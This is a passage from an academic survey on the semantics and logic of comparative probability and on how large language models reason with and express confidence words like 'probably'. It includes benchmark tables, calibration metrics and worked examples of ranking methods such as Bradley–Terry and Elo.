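- Argentina or England is likelier to win than China or Denmark.
- Brazil or China is likelier to win than Argentina or Denmark.
- Denmark is likelier to win than Argentina or China.
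- Argentina, China or Denmark is likelier to win than Brazil or England.

No probability function makes all four statements true. Holliday and Icard doubt that English speakers would hear a contradiction in them, and this is the simplest kind of example that could separate the accounts. Ordinary speakers also fail to recognise many complicated truths of propositional logic, but those truths follow from simple principles they accept. The stronger conditions on comparative probability don't seem to follow from anything simpler.

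A defender of probability semantics can reply that people just lack the patience to add up the four claims, and that anyone who believed all of them would be reasoning badly. This reply has some force, since the trader can profit from such an agent. But it is about how people ought to reason, and the dispute was about what the words mean. A chatbot that asserted all four claims would be incoherent, but it might still be using "likelier" correctly.

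Holliday and Icard also repair Kratzer's approach directly. They keep the ranking of worlds, but for A to be at least as likely as B, each B-world must be paired with its own A-world that ranks at least as high. The outcomes 2 and 3 can no longer both be paired with 1, so the disjunction problem disappears. For a fair die, the rule amounts to counting faces. If four worlds rank a, b, c, d from highest to lowest, "a or b" is likelier than "b or c", but the rule doesn't compare a with "b or c". Kratzer's 1991 rule would make a likelier than "b or c", although the ranking doesn't show how far a is above the others.

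The repaired rule also handles every pattern in the table correctly, and Marushak's *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* reports that many took this to undercut the main argument for probability semantics. But a theory of meaning must also make sentences true in the right situations, not just validate the right inferences. Suppose a die is loaded so that 1 has a probability of 0.9. "It will probably land on 1" should be true, but the five other outcomes cannot each be paired with a different world where it lands on 1 if there is only one such world. One could divide that outcome into many worlds, but then the number of worlds would be serving as a measure of probability.

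Infinite cases cause a separate difficulty. If a lottery had infinitely many equally ranked tickets, one could pair each ticket n with ticket 2n. "An even ticket will win" would then be as likely as "some ticket will win", even though an odd ticket might win. Holliday and Icard's result excludes such rankings by assumption.

### Logics of comparative probability

Logicians have also built formal languages that can combine these comparisons, as in "if A is more likely than B, then C is not more likely than D". Krister Segerberg in 1971 and Peter Gärdenfors in 1975 gave axioms that are enough to derive every statement of this kind that holds for all probability functions. The axioms include an infinite series, with one version of Scott's condition for each length of list.

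Each axiom has to spell out, using only "and", "or" and "not", that two lists contain equally many truths. For two lists of four propositions there are 70 ways for this to happen, and for two lists of ten there are 184,756. Delgrande and Renne, in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, avoid this by letting the language compare sums. They write A ⊕ B for the probabilities of A and B taken together, so that the system can express

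P(A) + P(B) ≤ P(C) + P(D)

without naming any number. A finite list of axiom schemes is then enough. One scheme allows a reasoner to combine two comparisons by adding their left sides and adding their right sides. Another says that when A and B are incompatible, A ⊕ B equals "A or B". Together with the remaining schemes, these are enough to derive a contradiction from the four comparisons in the five-state ordering.

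The choice between comparing single propositions and comparing sums might look like the boundary between qualitative and quantitative reasoning. Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argue that a more important boundary separates languages that involve only addition from those that also involve multiplication. They compare how hard it is to decide whether some probability function satisfies a given statement:

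| Language | What it can express | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | A is at least as likely as B | NP-complete |
| Sums | P(A) + P(B) is at least P(C) | NP-complete |
| Independence | A and B are independent | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Conditional comparisons | A given B is at least as likely as C given D | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Polynomials | P(A) × P(B) is at least P(C) | ∃ℝ-complete |

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes a long time. A problem is complete for a class when it is one of the hardest problems in that class. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists conjecture that ∃ℝ is harder than NP.

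Deciding whether a set of comparisons is coherent stays within NP, despite the huge number of combinations of true and false, because the solutions are small. If twelve comparisons among thirty independent claims are coherent, then by a standard fact about linear programming, some probability function satisfies them all and gives positive probability to at most thirteen combinations. Given that function, anyone can check it quickly.

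Adding sums to the language therefore makes the problem no harder, and it even simplifies the axioms, since Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite set of axioms suffices for comparisons alone. Conditional comparisons are different because a conditional probability is a ratio, and comparing two ratios means multiplying. Suppose "A and B" is exactly as likely as not, and A given B is exactly as likely as B. Then P(A and B) = ½, and

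½ / P(B) = P(B), so P(B) = 1/√2.

Two statements without numbers have forced a probability to be irrational, which comparisons and sums alone can never do. For the same reason, the linear programming test described earlier works for "rain is more likely than snow" but not in general for "rain would make a delay more likely".

### Tests of language models

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 29 models inferences with "if", "might" and "must" and asked whether each conclusion followed. Some versions used invented words so that the models could not rely on world knowledge. On patterns that are uncontroversially valid or invalid, accuracy ranged from 45% to 89.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all the models accepted the inference from "the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs" to "the keys might be both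 upstairs and downstairs".

Holliday and colleagues also tested reasoning about likelihood directly. Suppose the Lakers have a 70% chance of winning a tournament, the Warriors 25% and the Celtics 5%. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is also likely (75%) that the Warriors won't win. Yet it is unlikely that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will, because in that case the Warriors win five times out of six. The test asked whether the conclusion of an argument of this form must be likely when the first premise is certain and the second is likely. The models that did best on other tests all said yes when they answered immediately, and most of them still did so at high rates after reasoning step by step.

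These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study left "probably" for later work. Some later studies also use only words that don't come in degrees. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) uses "possible" and "impossible", and *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) changes one rule of a modal logic at a time to test whether models follow the change.

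*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences involving "probably". It used ten valid and three invalid patterns based on Yalcin's work, but not the disjunction pattern. The models answered yes or no, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or reduced wherever possible. Because a model that always answers "yes" can score well on valid patterns, the paper reported a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. Random answers give a floor of 0.5, and only 9 of the 29 models exceeded it. When the test was restricted to seven basic patterns, only 10 did.

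The floor probably understates how well the stronger models reason, because half of it depends on reversed questions. After "Ann might be at the party", for example, a model may have to answer whether it is false that Ann will probably be there, and "yes" is counted as correct. But "might" leaves open whether she will probably be there, so "no" is at least as good an answer. "Yes" is clearly correct only when the question is about the inference itself, such as whether it is invalid to conclude that she will probably be there. Gemma 4 31B scored 1.00 on questions worded in terms of what is valid or invalid to conclude, but it gave the expected "yes" to only 37% of all reversed questions about invalid inferences.

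Accuracy was 29.2% on another reversed wording, which began "Does it not follow that". In ordinary English, a "yes" to such a question often means that the conclusion does follow. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this use of "not" is ambiguous.

The questions without negation are better evidence:

| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected | Competence floor |
|---|---|---|---|
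| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 0.570 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 0.455 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | 0.233 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 0.095 |

The first two models in the table distinguish valid from invalid inferences well, but the two smallest mostly give the same answer to every question. Ten of the 29 models scored above one half on both kinds of question.

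Across all the models, the hardest pattern was the step from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B", which is invalid for the same reason that closure under conjunction fails for a Lockean threshold. Accuracy varied with the wording: Sonnet 4.6 rejected the step 96.5% of the time when two people might attend one party, but only 56.5% of the time when one person might attend an event and give a presentation. The logic of these two versions may differ, though Hasan and colleagues treat it as the same. If the presentation is part of the event, giving it entails attending, so doing both is exactly as likely as giving the presentation, and the conclusion is true whenever the premises are.

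GPT-5.4-mini also made errors on the valid converse, which cannot be excused in the same way. Given the premise that two people would probably both be at a party, it accepted in 23% of cases that the first would probably be there and in 66% that the second would, although the order of the names should make no difference.

Hasan and colleagues contrast their results with a 2026 study by Pegah Imannezhad, Emmanuel Pothos and Andy Wills, who asked GPT-5 for numerical ratings and found them internally coherent. The findings don't directly conflict. Hasan and colleagues did not test GPT-5, and they asked for yes-or-no answers, which a model could get wrong even if its numerical ratings were coherent.

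Wording matters for direct comparisons too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a model called Jev which was more probable, that a person had a certain occupation or that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original description and incorrectly in all 500 with an edited one. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. Tversky and Kahneman made problems of this form famous, so the original, or something close to it, may have been in Jev's training data, which makes the perfect score there weak evidence that Jev follows monotonicity. The errors on the edited version are strong evidence that it doesn't do so reliably.

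## Whether language models use confidence words consistently

A model can draw the right inferences from "probably" and still mislead people when it uses the word. Suppose a chatbot writes that the Eiffel Tower probably opened in 1889, and a reader takes this to mean a 70% chance. The chatbot might use "probably" for 85%, so the reader underestimates its confidence. Researchers look for this problem by asking models to turn words into numbers. The chatbot might also use the word for 85% in one conversation and 60% in the next, which researchers look for by repeating that request in different forms. Or it might attach the same number to "probably" as the reader does, but write the word however confident it is. Researchers look for this by comparing a model's words with a separate estimate of its confidence.

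### How people and models turn words into numbers

People don't fully agree on what these words mean. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies in which people gave numbers for 52 expressions, and found broad agreement about most of them. The clearest exception was "possible", which some people placed near 0 and others near 50. Both readings are reasonable, since "possible" can mean either that nothing rules something out or that it has a chance worth taking seriously. The human average of about 37 lies between the two groups and may match what few individual readers take the word to mean.

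It is also hard to tell how much confidence a whole sentence expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of hedged answers and kept only 12,762, discarding those too far from the ratings of their most careful participants. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but Tao and colleagues accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably express either 30% or 70% confidence.

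In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) compared 19 models with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. They gave each model 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", one at a time and without any surrounding sentence. The model had to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times for each expression.

Petridis and colleagues report that the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. The agreement on those three is weak evidence, because the prompt defined 0 as definitely not happening, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely happening. The claim about order is also doubtful, because the models' average for "possible" was about 51, level with "even chance", whereas people place "possible" well below an even chance. Ratings also differed most between models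 for "possible".

The models gave higher numbers than people did to both positive words such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely". On average, the gap was 2.1 percentage points larger for negative words, but that difference was only borderline significant, and Petridis and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

They also tested whether opposites mirror each other. If a model reads "unlikely" as 20 and "likely" as 80, the two numbers add up to 100. The antonym gap is the amount by which a pair misses that total:

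gap = (average for the word) + (average for its opposite) − 100

| Pair | Gap for models | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |

The models' vocabulary is more symmetrical than people's. In the table, the models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" together were 10.7 points higher than people's.

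A gap is not a sign of incoherence. Suppose a reader takes "likely" to mean 70 and "unlikely" to mean 15, a gap of −15. If rain is likely, this reader gives dry weather a 30% chance and would not call it unlikely. The 70% and 30% chances are coherent because they sum to 100%, and the probability axioms don't require English to have a word for 30% that is the opposite of "likely".

### From number to word and back

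A model's words for numbers and its numbers for words may each be sensible but still not agree. To check this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, such as 80, and asked for a matching word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If the model's phrase for 80 was "likely" and its number for "likely" was 74, the roundtrip error was 6. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

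For comparison, a model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, because numbers chosen evenly between 0 and 100 are 25 away from 50 on average. A model that gives only a few different numbers will also always have some error. With k numbers, its lowest possible average error is 25/k, which it reaches by dividing the scale into k equal parts and answering with the middle of each.

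| Model | Different numbers given | Unavoidable error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

Twelve of the 19 models had an average error below 10, and four would have had a smaller error if they had always answered 50. Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's final answers thousands of times to see how often a random pairing with the original numbers was as accurate as the real one. For Mistral 7B, about 10% of the shuffles were that accurate, so there is no good evidence that its final answers were related to the original numbers. GPT-5.4-nano's answers were related to the original numbers, but so loosely that always answering 50 would have produced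 a smaller error.

Models failed at different steps. Gemma 4 8B chose about three different phrases when given the same number five times, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one. GPT-5.4-nano chose phrases fairly consistently but made errors when turning them back into numbers. Within model families, smaller models usually had larger errors.

A model can pass the roundtrip test and still use confidence words differently from people. If it called 80% "unlikely" and converted "unlikely" back to 80%, its error would be 0. The test is therefore informative only alongside the comparison with how people interpret these words.

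### How the surrounding text changes a reading

Asking for a short explanation along with the number made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. A few models also made new kinds of errors. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or 90% after reversing the scale or citing missing context. In one trial, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. These answers reflect a misunderstanding of the task and provide little evidence of how the models interpret the words.

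Testing confidence words in isolation also misses the effect of the statements they accompany. According to Petridis and colleagues, Catarina Belem and colleagues found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanies a statement they believe than when it accompanies one they disbelieve. Suppose Tom thinks it likely that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and someone asks a model how confident Tom is. The model's own disbelief would tend to lower its answer, although it is irrelevant to the question. People show the same bias to a much smaller degree. A model that summarises other people's forecasts could therefore distort those it disagrees with, even if it had scored perfectly on a list of isolated words.

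### Choosing a word for a known probability

A chatbot may also have to put someone else's numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models the output of an imaginary forecasting system, in settings ranging from cancer diagnosis to restaurant recommendations. Each forecast was a set of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

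The score is the share of comparisons in which the stronger phrase went to the forecast with the higher value, counting ties as half, minus a penalty for phrases the model never used. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78, Qwen3-4B 0.70 and the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 0.18. For each central value, GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time. Its choices also fitted the probability ranges that experts assign to these phrases, with an average error of 0.08.

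No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that even the best models lack a reliable vocabulary for certainty, but the scoring exaggerates the failure. A model that put all the forecasts in perfect order using only two of the seven phrases would score between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the form of the penalty. Leaving some phrases unused was also reasonable, because even the most scattered forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which is too little to call "completely uncertain".

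The main scoring also judged certainty by a hidden setting that controlled the scatter, but the same setting produces less scatter around 5% than around 50%. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The models still chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" for most forecasts. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not help, so their difficulty was in choosing the phrase rather than calculating the statistics.

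The two studies disagree about whether readers would underestimate or overestimate the probabilities that models express in words. Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate them, since models attach higher numbers to words than people do. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the model attaches to that word. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models tended to choose phrases too strong for the forecast, which would lead readers to overestimate. The studies used different tasks, different human standards and mostly different models, so it would be unwise to correct for either bias in general.

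### Whether the words follow the model's own confidence

A chatbot answering a question is not given a probability to put into words. Its words are useful reports of confidence only if it chooses different words at different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* without assuming that models use words as people do. A model might write "perhaps" only when it is nearly sure, and a reader who knew this could still interpret the word correctly.

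They define the marker internal confidence of a phrase as

the average of the model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used the phrase

The researchers estimated confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and taking the share that did not contradict the sentence. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the marker internal confidence of "I think" would be their mean, 0.7. The researchers calculated this value separately for each of 13 models on each of 11 datasets, and treated the absence of any hedge as a separate marker. Like other estimates from repeated sampling, this one may differ from the model's credence.

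Liu and Cohan then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences that contained the same phrase. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different one. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

One reason for the rise is that the meaning of a phrase changed with the difficulty of the questions. In eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a phrase correlated at 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset. "I think" therefore tended to express less confidence on hard questions than on easy ones, so a reader would need to know the difficulty of the questions to interpret the phrase.

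A model's phrases can predict its confidence with little error and still convey nothing. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, its confidence is close to 1 in almost every sentence, so any phrase predicts it well. Liu and Cohan therefore also measured how far apart the phrases were, by taking the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence within a dataset and dividing it by the mean. The results ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, but its phrases were among the least distinct, at 0.08. If the mean were 0.8, that would be a standard deviation of about 0.06.

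Liu and Cohan argue that the models' confidence did not cause the small differences between phrases, because it generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a dataset. But that range depends only on the lowest and highest values, so most sentences could still have had confidences near the top, which would leave less room for the phrases to differ.

### How faithful the words are to a human reader

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used the ordinary human meaning of the words as their standard. They gave each claim in a model's answer a decisiveness from 0 to 1, meaning how sure the wording would sound to a reader, and compared it with the model's confidence:

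faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Another language model rated decisiveness, and its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.67. The final score weights every level of confidence equally, so a model can't do well just by being sure of most answers.

Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the 16 models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54. A model that always sounded completely sure would score 0.5, because its decisiveness would exceed its confidence by one half on average. The models came close to this behavior, often using no hedges even when their sampled answers disagreed. When they were instructed to hedge if uncertain, the averages rose only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best instruction for each dataset.

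### Attempts to improve the choice of words

Liu, Yona and colleagues also use the name MetaFaith for their proposed remedy, an instruction that describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On a set of trivia questions, it raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. Examples of hedges without the description produced roughly half to three quarters of the gain, depending on the model. People preferred answers produced with MetaFaith to those produced with a simpler instruction 83% of the time.

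However, a model that hedged every claim to the same moderate degree would also score 0.75, because with decisiveness fixed at 0.5 and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average difference is 0.25. The improved scores therefore don't show that the models hedged more when they were less sure. Liu and Cohan later tried an instruction of this kind on four models, and the phrases became less distinct in all four. The spread fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. This would be expected if the instruction made the models hedge more often but no more selectively.

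Training can produce more selective hedging. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 questions and used the disagreement among the ten to assign each question one of five confidence levels. They then trained the model on answers that stronger models had worded to match those levels. On one set of new questions, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by their hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On a harder set it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, but the untrained model reached 0.66 when it was just told to hedge. Refusals counted as zero confidence in these figures, so part of the improvement may come from refusals rather than better hedges.

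Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the choice of hedge to a separate procedure:

1. Estimate the model's confidence in its answer, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Adjust the estimate with a curve fitted to earlier questions, so that it matches how often such answers were correct.
3. Look up the five hedges whose perceived confidence is closest to the adjusted value, in a list prepared in advance.
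4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of those hedges.

When the procedure started from agreement among samples, it reduced the expected calibration error of the wording by an average of 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The reduction on exam questions was 30% when Yeh and colleagues used the curve fitted to the reading questions. The procedure worked less well when the rewriting model received the adjusted confidence without any suggested hedges.

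Three small language models, not human readers, judged how confident each rewritten answer sounded. The same models had helped prepare the list of hedges, which favours the procedure. One was a Mistral model and another a Llama model, and small models from both families were among the worst in the roundtrip test. Yeh and colleagues did check the three models' judgments against human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected.

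The procedure also matches hedges to accuracy, whereas faithfulness requires matching them to the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all 20 samples, but answers this consistent are correct only 70% of the time. The procedure would add a hedge such as "probably", although the model's estimated confidence is 1. The hedge helps a reader judge whether the answer is right, but it no longer reflects how sure the model was.

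### How far the words form an ordinal scale

Words could form an ordinal scale even if the confidence behind each one changed from task to task, as long as they stayed in the same order. To test this, Liu and Cohan ranked each model's phrases by marker internal confidence on every dataset and calculated the rank correlation between datasets. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, and for 11 of the 13 models it was at least 0.68. This looks like a fairly stable order. But the rankings included unhedged sentences, and removing these changed the result for most of the models in their main comparison:

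| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

An item that ranks first on every dataset can greatly raise the rank correlation between datasets. Suppose the order of four hedges is "probably", "I think", "perhaps", "possibly" on one dataset and "perhaps", "probably", "possibly", "I think" on another. Their rank correlation is 0. If unhedged sentences come first on both datasets, the correlation for all five items is 0.5, although the order of the hedges has not changed. The effect is larger with fewer hedges. Two hedges in opposite orders have a correlation of −1, and adding a shared first item raises it to 0.5.

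Most of the stability therefore comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The larger models' phrases also tended to form several clusters within their narrow range, which suggests there may be a few broad levels of confidence. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception in the table, but it is one small model.

The order among hedges is weaker than the order found with isolated words and supplied forecasts, partly because the vocabulary differs. "Unlikely", "likely" and "almost certain" have a conventional order that a model can learn from text. Models answering questions also write phrases such as "I think" and "it seems", which have no agreed order in English. The tasks also differ, since a model can rank "likely" below "almost certain" without choosing between them according to its own confidence.

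For the strongest models, the standard probability words form an ordinal scale when someone asks what the words mean or supplies the probability. The main exception is "possible". The hedges that models choose for their own answers support a much coarser ranking, in which models are usually more confident in unhedged claims than in hedged ones. Researchers who rank a model's claims by their wording should treat most hedges as ties and compare only claims from tasks of similar difficulty.

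## Whether pairwise comparisons of confidence form a ranking

If a chatbot hedges two answers with "probably", a reader cannot tell which it is more confident in. One way to find out is to ask it to compare them. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, call this relative confidence estimation. The model first answers each question separately. The researcher then shows it two of the questions with its answers and asks, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The model must choose one, so it cannot report a tie.

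Suppose a chatbot has answered questions about when the Eiffel Tower opened, how tall it is, and who designed it. Asked to compare its confidence in these answers in pairs, it is surer of the year than of the height, surer of the height than of the designer, and surer of the designer than of the year. These comparisons form a cycle, so no ranking or set of percentages fits all three, because the year would have to be above itself.

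Because the three answers are logically independent, strict comparisons of them are incoherent only if they form a cycle. Three pairs allow eight patterns of choices, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

### Answers that vary between runs

A model may answer the same comparison differently on different runs, so one cycle could be an accident. Researchers therefore often apply transitivity to the probability that the model picks one item over another. Weak stochastic transitivity is the rule that

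if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ ½.

If this holds for every three items, the majority answers form a ranking, possibly with ties.

A cycle among majority answers does not show that the model was incoherent on any single run. Suppose the chatbot follows one of three orderings, each on a third of its runs:

| Ordering, from most to least confident | Year or height? | Height or designer? | Designer or year? |
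|---|---|---|---|
| Year, height, designer | Year | Height | Year |
| Height, designer, year | Height | Height | Designer |
| Designer, year, height | Year | Designer | Designer |
| Majority answer | Year (2/3) | Height (2/3) | Designer (2/3) |

The majority answers to pairwise comparisons can form a cycle even when the answers in each run follow a transitive ordering. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century for voters who rank three candidates. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that something similar happens inside language models, which learn from text by millions of authors and from the feedback of many annotators. Averaging confidence percentages over the same runs could not produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

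A mixture of orderings can explain only some cycles. Any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so under a mixture the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In the table they add up to exactly 2. If each majority were 70%, the sum would be 2.1, which no mixture of orderings could produce.

A model's choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting any mixture of orderings. For example, a model might always pick A over B and B over C, but pick A over C only half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity allows this, but no mixture can produce it, because every ordering in the mixture would have to put A above C.

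### How aggregation turns comparisons into scores

Comparing every pair of questions takes many queries. Shrivastava and colleagues used sets of 250 questions, which contain 31,125 pairs, and paired each question with up to 15 others chosen at random, covering at most about 12% of the pairs. To get a full ranking from these answers, they used rank aggregation methods designed for games such as chess. Each question is treated as a player, and each comparison as a match won by the question the model is more confident about.

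The Bradley–Terry method gives each question i a positive score sᵢ and assumes that

P(i wins against j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose the chatbot makes each of its three comparisons 15 times. It favours the year over the height 10 times, the height over the designer 10 times, and the year over the designer 12 times. Scores of 4 for the year, 2 for the height and 1 for the designer fit these results exactly:

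P(year over height) = 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3
P(height over designer) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3
P(year over designer) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5

Real answers seldom fit so well, and a computer then looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

Bradley–Terry returns scores even when the answers are cyclic. Suppose the chatbot favours the year over the height in 11 of 15 comparisons, the height over the designer in 10 of 15, and the designer over the year in 10 of 15. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks the items by their total wins, which are 16 for the year, 15 for the designer and 14 for the height. This ranking contradicts the majority answer on two of the three pairs, but a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell.

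Elo ratings, the system used in chess, can depend on the order in which the comparisons arrive. The chance that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/K))

and after each match the winner takes K × (1 − its chance of winning) points from the loser. With K at 400 and every question starting at 1,000, suppose the year beats the height, the height then beats the designer, and the designer then beats the year. The final ratings are about 1,104 for the height, 1,075 for the designer and 821 for the year. If the year's win over the height comes last instead of first, the designer finishes top and the height bottom.

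Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the final scores so that the lowest in each set became 0 and the highest became 1. The scores of 4, 2 and 1 above would become 1, 1/3 and 0. These values depend on the other questions in the set, so they are not probabilities of being right. The question about the designer would get 0 even if the chatbot were 95% sure of its answer, as long as it was surer of the other two. Adding a much easier question to the set would also lower the value for the question about the height, even if the chatbot's confidence in that answer stayed the same.

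### Whether the rankings separate right answers from wrong ones

The study tested five models current in 2024 on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from chemistry and law to common sense. Shrivastava and colleagues compared the rankings with two other ways of measuring confidence. One asked the model directly for a number from 0 to 1. The other, self-consistency, sampled 15 answers with stated confidences and combined them into one answer and one score.

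Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC) for selective classification, which is the model's accuracy on the fraction of questions it is most confident about, averaged over all sizes of that fraction. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets two right. If it ranks the two right answers first, its accuracy on the top one, two, three and four questions is 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which averages 0.79. If it ranks them last, the average is 0.21.

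In the following table, the comparison columns use TrueSkill, an aggregation method that also tracks how uncertain each score is. AUROC is again the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one.

| Model | AUC, direct | AUC, self-consistency | AUC, comparisons | AUROC, direct | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
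| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

With the best aggregation method for each model, comparisons improved the AUC by an average of 3.5 percentage points over direct reports and 1.7 points over self-consistency. Comparisons beat direct reports for every model and on both measures. One likely reason is that models often report the same confidence for different questions when asked directly. In earlier work by the same researchers, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 to half of all questions.

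The advantage over self-consistency is less certain, because more than half of it comes from Llama 3.1 405B. Without that model, the average gain in AUC falls to 0.9 points. AUC also rises when a model gets more answers right, and self-consistency can change the answers as well as the confidence. On AUROC, which measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, comparisons beat self-consistency for two of the five models. Both methods used about 15 model calls per question, while a direct report needs only one.

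Part of the ranking may reflect how hard the questions look. When Shrivastava and colleagues hid GPT-4o's answers and asked it which question was more difficult, the AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.819, not far below the 0.840 for direct reports. The fall suggests the model uses its answers when it compares confidence, although the test also changed the wording of the request. Asking GPT-4o to explain its choice did not help, and it sometimes invented evidence for an answer.

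### Cycles in other kinds of comparison

A ranking can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well even if some of the comparisons behind it are cyclic. Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional circular preferences but do not report how often they occurred. With 250 questions and 15 random pairings for each, their procedure should produce roughly 4,000 groups of three questions in which all three pairs were compared, and counting the cycles among these groups would give an estimate.

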